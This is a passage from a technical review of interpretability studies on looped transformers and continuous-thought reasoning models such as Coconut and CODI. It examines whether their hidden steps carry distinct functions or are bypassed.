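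The repeated-steering results support the same conclusion. Three of the six-loop models naturally moved two nodes per loop. In these models, two consecutive two-hop moves succeeded 85–98% of the time, compared with only 18–23% for two consecutive one-hop moves. In the model that slowed from two nodes per loop to one, the two-hop moves succeeded 68% of the time and the one-hop moves 94%.

In another experiment, Ouro had four loops to repeatedly delete the leftmost adjacent pair of opposites, such as "near far", from a list of words and name the pair it deleted at a given step. One version had learned to make one deletion per loop, while the other had learned only to give the requested answer at the end. With a map trained on up to eight deletions, the answer-only version got 98.0% right on deletions five to eight, and the step-by-step version got 7.8%. Making eight deletions in four loops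 requires more than one per loop, and the answer-only version had already learned to finish four deletions in three loops. Each version was trained only once.

A map might also work by changing the model's record of how many hops remain. The block could then apply the same rule as before but follow more hops. The state would still determine which move the block makes, but it would be misleading to describe "one-hop" and "two-hop" as separate operations inside the block.

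### Tracing the influence of training examples

Another method measures how training examples affect each loop. An existing technique, TracIn, compares gradients, which describe how changing each weight would change a model's loss. If two examples have gradients that point in the same direction, training on one should help with the other. Because a looped model uses the same weights several times, its gradient is a sum of contributions from all the loops. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, use this to divide the influence of a training example on a test example between the loops of the test run:

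influence at loop *t* = Σ (learning rate × training gradient · test gradient from loop *t*),

where the sum runs over saved versions of the model and the dot is an inner product. Adding up the loops gives the original score. A score near zero can therefore turn out to be a large positive influence in one loop cancelled by a negative one in another.

One model ran one loop per bit to tell whether a string had an odd number of ones. On the string 0101…, influence rose and fell every four loops, and the hidden state at the answer position moved through four clusters in turn. A table that assigned an answer to each cluster gave the right answer for all new alternating strings and about 93% of the model's ordinary test set.

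A model that repeats a single operation can still produce a four-loop cycle. With 0101…, a rule that read one bit per loop and updated a running answer would do so, because the answers go 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeat. But the input may not explain the whole pattern. In the parity models of *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, accuracy across many different strings also showed bands with a period of four when the researchers varied the number of loops. The state in such models may contain a cyclical record of how many loops have run.

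On harder Sudoku puzzles, influence lasted into later loops, and extra loops helped most. On maths problems, the last loop of a chat model with 328 million parameters usually accounted for at least half of all influence, whether the model ran two loops or sixteen. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its loops.

Influence concentrated in the last loop may have a simpler explanation, because a uniform, shrinking update would also produce it. In the recurrence *h*(*t*+1) = 0.5*h*(*t*) + *b*, every step adds the same weight *b* and halves the effect of each earlier use. The last use of *b* accounts for 53% of its total effect after four steps and 50% after sixteen, even though the update does not depend on the step number. Kaissis and colleagues also caution that their scores measure the similarity of gradients and do not prove that removing an example would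 change the model's behaviour.

### Loops that triple their reach

Progress can also speed up while the rule stays the same. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that decides which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. Its input is a matrix *P* that links each node to itself and its neighbours. Multiplying *P* by itself links nodes two steps apart, and multiplying by *P* again links nodes three steps apart.

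Their simplified attention block multiplies three copies of its current state together, so every loop triples the reach. After one loop it is 3 steps, after two it is 9, and after six it is 729. The state after *t* loops is

*H*ₜ = *E* + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (*P*^(3ᵗ) − *E*),

where *E* is a matrix that links all nodes equally and γ is a number that depends on the learned weights. If γ is 1, the model simply keeps extending its reach. Training usually makes γ slightly smaller than 1, because this reduces the errors that remain at the training depth. Further loops then gradually erase the differences between connected and unconnected nodes.

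Suppose 90% of the graph's part of the state, the term in brackets, remains after three loops. The exponent is 13 after three loops and 364 after six, which is 28 times as large. Only 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, therefore remains after six loops. Extra loops thus help up to a point and then create false connections. One model trained with three loops on four-node paths correctly identified every connection in two separate 16-node paths after six loops, but failed with too few or too many loops.

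Yang and colleagues prove that training with more loops than the training graphs need can extend this useful range, provided that training reaches the best solution, which can be difficult. When γ began at about 0.96, models trained with up to four loops learned, while those trained with six or eight stayed near their initial loss. At six loops, the factor multiplying the graph's part of the state starts at 0.96³⁶⁴, less than one millionth, which leaves almost no signal to learn from.

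The proof covers one simplified design, without softmax, feed-forward layers or the usual residual connection. The tripling comes from the architecture, and training only affects how well the graph information is preserved. Zhang and colleagues' models were less constrained and learned to move at a constant speed. In both cases, training depth affects how far additional loops can safely go.

### The same rule applied to different states

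In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested how much the state entering a loop matters in two released Ouro models. Two-hop questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" required the model to find Bob's box and then its colour. After one loop, both models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but got 42% and 35% of the two-hop ones wrong.

In attention, a token's query determines which tokens it takes information from. Mu and Wang took the queries at the last token from loop 3 and put them into loop 1, at the same layers and heads. This corrected 90% of the questions that the smaller model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3, and 97% of such questions for the larger model. Queries from another question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing among four colours. The weights in loop 1 could therefore complete the second hop, given suitable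 queries.

The effect was much weaker on natural questions, where the later queries corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% for queries from another question. The later queries made almost no difference in the smaller model. On the colour questions, the smaller model succeeded only at ranking four given answers, since its first loop did not generate a colour.

Massoli and colleagues studied a model that answered ten-hop questions from stored facts in six loops. They replaced the part of its state that identified the current entity with the same part from another question. When the replacement introduced a different entity at loops 2 to 5, the final answer followed the new entity's chain in 79–97% of cases. When the other question had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. The rest of the computation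 therefore depended on the current entity and hardly at all on the route to it.

The number of hops per loop still varied. After changes at loops 2 to 4, the next two entities usually followed the new chain within one loop, while the third did so in 31–71% of cases, depending on when the change was made. The state must therefore contain more than the current entity. Because the weights are shared, every loop applies the same rule to the state, but the state determines whether the model advances one hop, several or none.

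## Continuous thoughts: what each step contributes

Like loops, continuous thoughts reuse the same weights, but each one adds a single new vector instead of updating the vector at every position. Coconut and CODI models usually produce six thoughts before they answer. Researchers have studied how much the answer depends on each thought and what information each one holds.

Li and colleagues base their case for distinct stages on Coconut and CODI models that use six continuous thoughts and are built from GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They tested the models on 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 1,221 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal.

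### Erasing one thought

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when one thought is replaced with zeros. A rate of 0.15 on GSM8K would mean about 198 changed answers. Li and colleagues found that the rate differed clearly between thoughts in the same model, and in several models it peaked at a middle thought. Several models had rates of 0.1 to 0.2 or more on GSM8K, while rates on CommonsenseQA were mostly below 0.1. Coconut models generally had higher rates than CODI models with the same base. Larger models had lower rates, but these still varied from thought to thought.

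Li and colleagues infer that arithmetic relies more on the hidden steps, but the answer format may explain part of the difference. A model choosing among five options can lose some confidence and still pick the same one, whereas a numerical answer changes if any digit does.

The toy recurrence showed that identical steps can have unequal effects, but there the effect rose steadily towards the last step. A peak in the middle needs another explanation, though the steps could still all have the same function. If an early thought is erased, the model can attend to the question again in later steps and repair the damage, and if a late one is erased, it can draw on earlier thoughts that hold the same information. Erasing a middle thought might do the most harm because both ways of recovering work less well there.

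The size of the effect also depends on whether the hidden state is replaced with zeros. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tests a model that can switch between written and hidden reasoning, on problems it had solved using hidden reasoning. Replacing the hidden state with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the hidden step lowered it by only 19 points, and substituting a random vector of the same length lowered it by 9.5 points. Most of the 66.7-point drop from zeroing therefore came from the zeros themselves rather than from the missing step.

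Li and colleagues also stopped the models early. Their solved fraction, *S*(*k*), is the share of questions that the model answers correctly after thought *k* or any earlier one. Suppose a model first answers two of five questions correctly after thought 1, another after thought 3 and another after thought 6, and never answers the fifth correctly. Then *S*(1) = 0.4, *S*(3) = 0.6 and *S*(6) = 0.8. On CommonsenseQA, *S*(*k*) rose over the first few thoughts and then levelled off, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth. Lucky guesses inflate *S*(*k*), but they are rare when the answer can be any number, so the rise on GSM8K is better evidence that later thoughts help. Larger models solved more questions after one thought. The shape of the curve did not depend consistently on whether the model used Coconut or CODI.

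### Influence that skips steps

To trace how thoughts affect later computation, Li and colleagues zeroed thought *t*, stopped the model after a later thought *s*, and fed it the correct answer one token at a time. At each token they compared the probabilities *p* from a normal run with the probabilities *q* from the altered one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

This is 0 when the two runs agree and grows as they diverge. Its average over tokens and questions is the influence *W*(*t*, *s*). An invented example with four thoughts shows how the measure works:

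| Altered thought | Read after thought 2 | Read after thought 3 | Read after thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | – | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.3 |

The entries add up to 2.0. Locality is the share of influence between neighbouring thoughts, here (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.25. Span is the average distance between thoughts, weighted by influence, here 2.15. A strict chain would score 1 on both. Li and colleagues also draw a graph with only the strongest arrow from each thought. In this example, all three arrows would lead to thought 4.

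For comparison, they trained the same base models to write out their reasoning and divided the text into up to six steps. Their locality was at least 0.6, and the strongest arrows mostly joined neighbouring steps. The models with continuous thoughts had clearly lower locality and longer spans, and more of their influence ended at the last two thoughts. In Coconut, the strongest arrows often ran from early thoughts straight to the last one. CODI's graphs varied more between base models.

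Six thoughts form 15 pairs, and five of those pairs are neighbours. If every pair had equal influence, locality would be 0.33 and span 2.33, so low locality can occur without special long-distance routes.

The measure also doesn't show the route by which a thought has its effect. A chain may amplify errors as it goes, but the answer can also attend to every earlier thought, so a large *W*(1, 4) might mean that thought 1 affects thought 4 or that it affects the answer directly. And if the model settles on a definite answer only at the end, any earlier change will have its largest measured effect there. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. Zeroing a continuous thought removes the whole step, but a written step usually spans several tokens, and Li and colleagues represented it by the vector at its last token, so the other tokens still hold most of the step's content.

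### Two answers at once

Li and colleagues then asked whether the models keep more than one possible answer open. They sampled several runs of each StrategyQA question and kept the questions that produced both "yes" and "no". At each thought, the superposition score is the smaller of the two probabilities:

*SS*(*t*) = min(*p*_yes, *p*_no).

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.1, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5.

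When Li and colleagues had the model score each answer to get the probabilities, the superposition score was low at every thought, so the model already favoured one answer. When they used a probe on the hidden state instead, the score was much higher and dropped only at the last thought. CODI models had higher probe scores than Coconut models. Li and colleagues conclude that a preference appears in the output before the alternative disappears from the hidden state.

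The probe result may have a simpler explanation. A probe that can extract nothing from a state also gives roughly even probabilities, so an unreadable state gets the same high score as one that supports both answers. The drop in score at the end could mean that the model finally rejects one answer, or that its last thought stores the preference in a form the probe can read.

### From unequal effects to different functions

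In a short summary for ICML 2026, Li and colleagues write that hidden reasoning is "not just a uniform stack of extra computation". Their longer account describes different thoughts as having different functions. Their measurements refute one kind of uniformity, because erasing different thoughts has different effects. They also give reasonable evidence that early thoughts affect the answer by some route other than a simple chain.

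These results are only indirect evidence on whether the thoughts carry out different sub-tasks, because a flip rate counts changed answers without recording what went wrong. The case for different functions would be much stronger if erasing the second thought made a model multiply incorrectly and erasing the fourth made it add incorrectly. Such a test needs questions whose intermediate results are known, and the experiments above did not track intermediate results.

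### A task with known intermediate results

Liang and Pan used a modular arithmetic task that meets this need, taken from 2024 work by Cabannes and colleagues. With inputs 7, 6 and 9, the first hop gives a bridge state of 7 × 6 + 1 = 43. The second gives 43 × 9 + 1 = 388, and the answer is the remainder after dividing by 50, which is 38. Liang and Pan's main model was a small CODI transformer with three layers and six thoughts.

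In two-hop problems, the bridge state was readable at all six thoughts, where the logit lens gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71. The last input, 9 in the example, was not readable at the thoughts but was readable at the position where the model answers. Attention patterns suggested that the answer position copies it directly from the question.

Patching confirmed these two routes. Liang and Pan doubled one input to create a corrupted run, then copied states from the normal run into it. In the example, changing 6 to 12 makes the bridge state 35 and the answer 16. Restoring the normal state recovered the right answer in about 80% of cases at the first thought, about 70% at the second, and never at late thoughts. When they corrupted the last input instead, restoring the thoughts had no effect, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always recovered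 the right answer.

The bridge state was already readable after two layers at the marker just before the first thought. When the second input was changed, restoring the normal state there also recovered every answer. The model therefore took the first hop before its first thought and the second at the answer position, so none of the six thoughts added a hop.

The thoughts were still useful, because the answer position got the bridge state from them. When Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one thought, accuracy was 87% with the first, 97% with the second and 94% with the third. When it could attend only to the marker before the thoughts, accuracy was 5%, even though the marker contained the same bridge state. The first few thoughts thus all seem to hold a result where the answer position can use it. This is closer to a shared role than to distinct stages, but the role is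 storage, not additional reasoning.

The thoughts showed more progress on three-hop problems. In most training runs, the first bridge state became readable in the early thoughts and the second near the end of the series. The patching results matched this order. Restoring the early thoughts helped most after a change to either of the first two inputs, while restoring the marker that follows the thoughts helped most after a change to the third. In some runs, only the second bridge state was readable.

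### Why most bridge states disappear

In problems with four or more hops, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last bridge state, or sometimes the last two. With five hops, the second-to-last state appeared in the early thoughts and the last near the end. The same pattern held for 31 hops, whether the model had one thought or twenty. Twenty thoughts give a three-layer model 63 layers in sequence, about two for each hop, so a simple shortage of depth does not explain why the earlier states are missing.

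They attribute the pattern to information loss. Suppose the last input in the example were 25 instead of 9. Multiplying any odd number by 25 and adding 1 leaves 26, and doing the same with any even number leaves 1. The model then needs to know only whether the bridge state is odd or even. More generally, let *d* be the greatest common divisor of the input and 50. Each hop then merges *d* old states into every new one:

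| Input | *d* | Possible states after the hop |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 25 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | 2 |

A task is compressible if its steps merge states in this way, because a short summary can then replace the full history. Division by a prime number such as 41 never merges states, because no input from 1 to 40 shares a factor with 41. Different states therefore always lead to different results, and an error in the first hop changes the final answer.

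With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge states. Liang and Pan calculate that an average of about 0.7 hops follow the most recent merge, and argue that a model can therefore concentrate on the end of the sequence. But most merges only halve the number of states. To erase an earlier state completely, the inputs that follow it must have a product divisible by 50. Three random inputs have such a product only 11% of the time, and at least nine are needed before it becomes more likely than not. Early results are nearly irrelevant in a 31-hop problem but usually still matter in a four-hop one, so information loss can only partly explain a change that begins at four hops.

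Liang and Pan compared CODI with a model that wrote out every step and one that answered directly, on sequences of up to 32 numbers. Accuracy depended on more than whether the divisor was prime:

| Divisor | Prime factors | Written steps | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 45 | 3, 3, 5 | 100.0% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 42 | 2, 3, 7 | 100.0% | 66.4% | 35.7% |
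| 50 | 2, 5, 5 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 44 | 2, 2, 11 | 97.3% | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 49 | 7, 7 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 | 2, 23 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 41 | 41 | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 | 43 | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 | 47 | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

CODI did best when all the prime factors were small. With 46, only one possible input (23) is a multiple of the large factor, so most of the information about earlier states survives, much as it does with a prime. The model that answered directly, without any continuous thoughts, declined in the same way, which suggests these divisors make the task harder in general. With 41, the bridge state stopped being readable even in two-hop problems.

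The training method also affected which states appeared. Removing the penalty that pulls CODI's student towards its teacher left the late bridge states readable, but removing the teacher's training as well made them disappear. The pattern therefore came mainly from learning to write the steps.

### The function-composition test

To test whether the results held beyond arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced multiplication with a fixed set of eight functions on 50 states. Each question gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply in order. Some functions are permutations, which never send two states to the same state and so lose no information. The others merge states. They could vary compressibility by changing the share of permutations, without changing the number of states or hops.

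| Functions that lose nothing | Two to four hops | Five hops | Seven or nine hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All bridge states readable | All readable | Only the last |
| 20–80% | All readable | Mostly the last | Only the last |
| All | All readable | Breaks down | Not even the last |

This is good evidence that compressibility matters beyond arithmetic, but it complicates the idea that information loss encourages a model to skip early steps. In the five-hop problems, the most compressible version was the one in which every bridge state appeared. Information loss seems to make the task easier, and the model represents every bridge state when the task is easy enough. Liang and Pan similarly argue that the change depends on how difficult the task is for a given model and amount of training, not on a particular number of hops.

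The evidence from longer sequences comes mostly from the logit lens, which can miss a state that the model stores in another format. A model could also combine neighbouring functions in pairs and reach the answer without computing most of the bridge states. The missing states are therefore evidence against hop-by-hop computation, but they do not by themselves show that the model failed to reason.

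### Early thoughts as points of control

Liang and Pan's patching results make early thoughts look more influential than late ones. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the same claim in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* for Coconut and CODI models with up to 8 billion parameters, and call early thoughts "causal hubs".

Their removal test supports this only weakly. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first reduced this to 8.7%. The first thought therefore accounted for 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if all six thoughts contributed equally. The share of changed answers fell as they kept more thoughts, but it would also fall if all thoughts mattered equally, because each one kept makes the run more like the original.

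Small edits had larger effects. Turning an early thought towards a vector associated with the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it a small step in the direction that most increased the correct answer's probability changed 24.1%. These edits show that an early thought can control the answer, but not what it normally contributes, because the experimenters chose directions to which the model was sensitive. The results would show that early thoughts are special only if the same edits worked less well on late ones.

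Chang and colleagues also replaced a model's whole series of thoughts with the series from another question. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. The transplanted thoughts moved the model towards the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30% for written reasoning. The researchers interpret this as the transfer of a plan, but any such plan had little effect on the final answers.

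Editing the second thought while the model answered questions raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the model and method. One point is about 13 problems, so a single improvement of this size could be chance. But all twelve GSM8K comparisons were positive, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

### The paths of Coconut and CODI

Another approach is to treat the six thoughts as points on a path and measure the path's shape. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-2-sized models on 8,792 GSM8K problems and concludes that CODI's states converge while Coconut's spread out.

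Their main measure of stability compares the lengths of consecutive steps:

λ(*t*) = ln(length of this step / length of the previous step).

Positive values mean the steps are getting longer. CODI's values were negative throughout, while Coconut's rose sharply at the third thought. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret this spike as the model exploring several lines of reasoning. They also found that Coconut's step from the second thought to the third was unusually short, and they interpret this as premature convergence. Both observations may describe the same event, because an ordinary step after a short one is enough to produce a spike. For example, steps of length 10, 4 and 10 would give −0.92 and then +0.92.

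Each step in CODI's path also pointed partly against the one before. Some reversal would occur even if the points were random and unrelated, because consecutive steps share a point. In a high-dimensional space, the average cosine between consecutive steps of such a random path is about −0.5.

In two-dimensional maps of the states, each of Coconut's six thoughts occupied its own region, while CODI's formed two clusters. Duraipandian and colleagues take the separate regions as a sign of "step-specific roles". But GPT-2 adds a different vector to the residual stream at each position in the text, so thoughts that had the same role could still occupy separate regions. Such patterns might also come from the training format rather than the feedback between thoughts. Aswal and colleagues test this possibility with models that have no feedback.

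### Intermediate results in word problems

The clearest evidence that individual thoughts have different roles comes from simple maths problems. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that a CODI model solved three-step problems by storing the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six thoughts. Duraipandian and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper, *Scratchpad Thinking*, which similarly describes CODI as alternating between thoughts that store results and thoughts that compute.

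If this is right, neighbouring thoughts have different roles, with one computing a value and the next storing it, and this pattern repeats. The model would then have distinct stages within each pair of thoughts and uniform depth across pairs, as looped models do when their layers specialise within each loop.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched the ten most likely tokens at each thought for whole solutions. One problem was to find how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model, 30 was the top token at one thought, 40 was the top token three thoughts later, and 70 appeared at the end. These numbers are the results of the two multiplications and the addition, in the order of the written solution.

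Across four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete valid solution in 65–93% of the problems the models got right and 24–36% of those they got wrong, when numbers from the question could count as part of the solution. Solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps were found only 2–8% of the time, so chance alone does not explain the matches.

They also checked whether the values changed correctly when the question changed. If a thought contains 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should make it contain 40. They made three such changes for each step, on 460 problems. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could recover a solution for 93% of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one check, and for 67% when every step had to pass all three. This ties particular thoughts to particular calculations, but it does not show that the answer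 depends on those thoughts. Both training methods start from written solutions, which may be why the hidden steps resemble those solutions.

### How the layers affect the thoughts

The number of layers in each pass can change what the thoughts do. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines Coconut models on logic puzzles that require working through a chain of categories. In models with two or four layers, trained from scratch, the favoured category moved along the chain from one thought to the next. In models with eight or twelve layers, the final category appeared early and the intermediate ones did not. A Coconut model built from a pretrained language model also favoured the final category from the first thought.

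A shallow model may need several passes to follow the chain, while a deeper one may finish in a single pass. The same puzzle and training method can then produce useful steps in the shallow model and steps that are nearly copies of each other in the deeper one. This resembles the looped models that took more hops per loop when they were trained with fewer loops.

It could also explain why extra thoughts do not reliably help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut models solved 32.7% of maths problems with six thoughts, 33.5% with nine and 31.3% with twelve. Each model was trained with its own number of thoughts, so none was tested on a longer series than it was trained on.

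## Whether the hidden steps are needed at all

A Coconut model might compute its answer across six continuous thoughts, or it might compute the answer while processing the question and carry it through the thoughts. Patterns in the thoughts alone cannot show which happens, because different parts of the training could produce the same pattern. Coconut adds positions between the question and the answer, feeds hidden vectors back to the first layer, and follows a curriculum that gradually removes written steps. To show that the feedback causes a pattern, researchers need a comparison model with the same added positions and curriculum but no feedback.

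Aswal and colleagues built such a model from GPT-2. It follows Coconut's format and curriculum but replaces each thought with a learned pause token. A second comparison model keeps the feedback, but its curriculum draws examples from other stages 30% of the time. They trained separate versions for graph questions and GSM8K maths problems.

### Search and scratchpads without feedback

The graph questions come from ProsQA, a test that Hao and colleagues designed for Coconut. Each question lists rules about invented categories, such as "Every dax is a wug", and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The categories are nodes and the rules are arrows. On average, a question has about 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and its answer is 3.5 hops away.

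Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after *k* thoughts and measured the probability it gave to categories at that depth. The probability was spread over several categories at first, and with more thoughts it concentrated on those that led to the answer. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which follows every branch one hop at a time.

The idea has theoretical support, as *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that one continuous thought can hold several search paths at once. The paper also measures how strongly trained thoughts point towards each node. In three training runs, the first thought scored 6.4 to 6.8 for nodes on the best path, 5.1 to 5.4 for all nodes at the edge of the search, and about −0.3 for unreachable nodes. By the fourth thought, the scores were 9.0 to 9.6 for the best path and 2.1 to 2.3 for the edge. The pattern was consistent across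 runs, but because they all used the same design, we cannot tell from them which part of the design causes it.

In Aswal and colleagues' tests, the pause-token model produced the same pattern without any feedback. The model with the disturbed curriculum had feedback but produced the reverse pattern, with probabilities that were high at shallow depths and fell at greater ones. The curriculum is a likely explanation, because at stage *k* it trains the model to write the step that follows the first *k*, and the test targets the start of that same step.

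These results do not rule out a search, because the pause-token model has twelve layers and could explore several branches within one pass. But the results remove the main reason for attributing the search to a series of thoughts.

The scratchpad claim concerns arithmetic. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's thoughts into tokens and found intermediate results from the written solutions, which suggested that the model stored its working there. In Aswal and colleagues' comparison, the pause-token model's decoded tokens matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, yet the pause-token model solved far fewer problems. Even a model trained to write out its steps showed a similar alternation between positions. GPT-2 without this training had almost no matches, so the decoding method alone does not produce them.

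In an ordered scratchpad, the first thought should also hold the first result, the second thought the second result, and so on. The match between thoughts and results fell sharply at later steps in every model. The intermediate results may still come from real calculations, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests with altered questions suggest, but a model does not need CODI's feedback or distillation to produce them.

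### Removing every thought

Aswal and colleagues next removed all the thoughts, or all the pause tokens, when running the finished models.

| Model | Graph questions | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
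| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

Coconut did not need its thoughts to answer the graph questions. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell by 28 points without them, but this drop probably overstates what the thoughts contribute, because the later part of its training included no examples without thoughts. The GPT-2 model that Shen and colleagues trained to answer directly got 19.1%.

Removing the latent thoughts from the model with the disturbed curriculum raised its arithmetic score by 8 points. Its training sometimes returned to the stage without latent thoughts, in which the model writes out every step. Removing the thoughts may have led it to write out the steps again, since its new score is close to that of the model trained on written steps.

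Comparing models that run as they did in training gives a fairer estimate of what feedback adds. Coconut beats the pause-token model by 9 points on arithmetic and by less than 3 on graph questions.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* confirms the result for graph questions in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. None lost more than one point without its hidden steps. But small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the questions lost far more. A two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and a twelve-layer model of GPT-2's width fell from 91.2% to 34.1%.

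These drops are also hard to interpret because the number of thoughts may determine how far along the path the model goes. The from-scratch training taught models to use *i* thoughts to predict the *i*th node on the path, so a model without thoughts might correctly name a nearer node and get no credit.

When the researchers held the size at about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a narrow twelve-layer model scored 72.4% and 70.0%. A shallow model seems to need the extra passes more. But depth does not always remove the need for them, since the wider twelve-layer model lost 57 points without them. Pretraining may matter too, because a pretrained model already has ways of connecting facts within one pass.

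### How much the training contributes

Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that if a model gives the same answer with fewer thoughts, its advantage may come from the training method rather than from the extra steps. A comparison in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* helps to separate the two. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in several ways on the same maths data:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
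|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 28.4% | 11.3% |
| Pause tokens | 33.7% | 14.6% |
| Written steps gradually removed, no thoughts added | 60.4% | 24.8% |
| Coconut | 76.1% | 46.6% |
| CODI | 76.4% | 48.3% |
| Written steps | 88.6% | 80.6% |

Gradually removing the written steps during training accounts for 32 points of Coconut's 48-point advantage over direct answers on GSM8K, but about 14 of 35 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Much of the benefit on easy problems therefore comes from training on written solutions. The rest suggests that continuous thoughts also help, especially on harder problems. The pause tokens here were trained without this gradual removal, so their low scores are weaker evidence for feedback than Aswal and colleagues' comparison.

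### Influence without dependence

If a model still answers correctly after losing its thoughts, it may have ignored them all along, or it may have switched to another route. Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to look for an influence that removal could miss. They ran the model on a question with a different answer, restored the original states at chosen positions, and measured

recovery = 1 − (divergence after patching / divergence before patching),

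where divergence is the distance of the output probabilities from those of the original run. If patching reduces it from 2.0 to 0.5, recovery is 0.75.

On graph questions, restoring the question's states recovered much of the original output, but restoring the thoughts recovered none. On arithmetic, restoring any single thought helped a little. Restoring all the thoughts while the question's states remained corrupted gave the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, so the arithmetic thoughts can override the question.

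On graph questions, deleting the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive did not reduce accuracy. Strongly amplifying them changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions, both in Coconut and in the pause-token model. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that dividing thoughts into "used" and "bypassed" is too crude. The test shows that the thoughts can affect the answer, but the amplification reached 100 times the normal strength. Together with the patching result, this suggests that the thoughts hardly affect these models' answers to graph questions in normal operation.

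On graph questions, the thoughts also barely change from one to the next in most of the models. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. For Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model, no fitted rule did much better than copying the previous thought. The exception was the model with the disturbed curriculum, which was also the only one to lose accuracy on these questions when its thoughts were removed. On arithmetic, copying failed for all three models with feedback, and a small neural network predicted their thoughts best. Copying still worked well for the pause-token model, which depended least on its extra positions.

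This pattern supports the view that the model hardly uses the hidden steps on graph questions and uses them more on arithmetic. It does not distinguish uniform depth from distinct stages, because applying the same rule at every step can still produce changing thoughts, as in the toy recurrence.

### Shortcuts under weak and strong supervision

If a model can skip its thoughts because training never required them, closer supervision might force it to use them. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four methods. Coconut and CODI use weak supervision, which mainly scores later text or one final state. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must recover the matching written step from each thought. CoLaR trains each thought to match the average of several consecutive written tokens (five in these experiments).

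Without any thoughts, CODI still solved about 30% of GSM8K problems when built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, while CoLaR solved almost none. On ProsQA, removing the thoughts made almost no difference to the accuracy of Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT, but CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing between two answers.

SIM-CoT shows that stronger supervision does not always prevent shortcuts. Its decoder ensures that a thought contains the written step, but the model can still answer directly from the question. CoLaR clearly depends on its thoughts, though its collapse may be partly due to a format it had not seen in training.

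Cui and colleagues also added noise to the vector at the end of the hidden reasoning, just before the answer. The noise was typically more than 100 times as long as the vector, so it effectively replaced it. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 34% to about 20%. When they did the same to the last token before the answer in a model with written reasoning, its accuracy fell almost to zero. They take Coconut's remaining accuracy as a sign that it uses shortcuts.

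The comparison is flawed because the model with written reasoning could still attend to all its earlier steps. Losing one token should not have removed the information it needed. The enormous vector may simply have disrupted its output, so the tests without thoughts are better evidence.

Stronger supervision also has a drawback, because thoughts that must match one written solution hold fewer alternatives. Cui and colleagues found that weakly supervised thoughts could encode several candidates for a step, but the models often dropped branches before exploring them. Even when more candidates were present, the final prediction did not reliably favour the right one.

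### Swapping and steering thoughts in larger models

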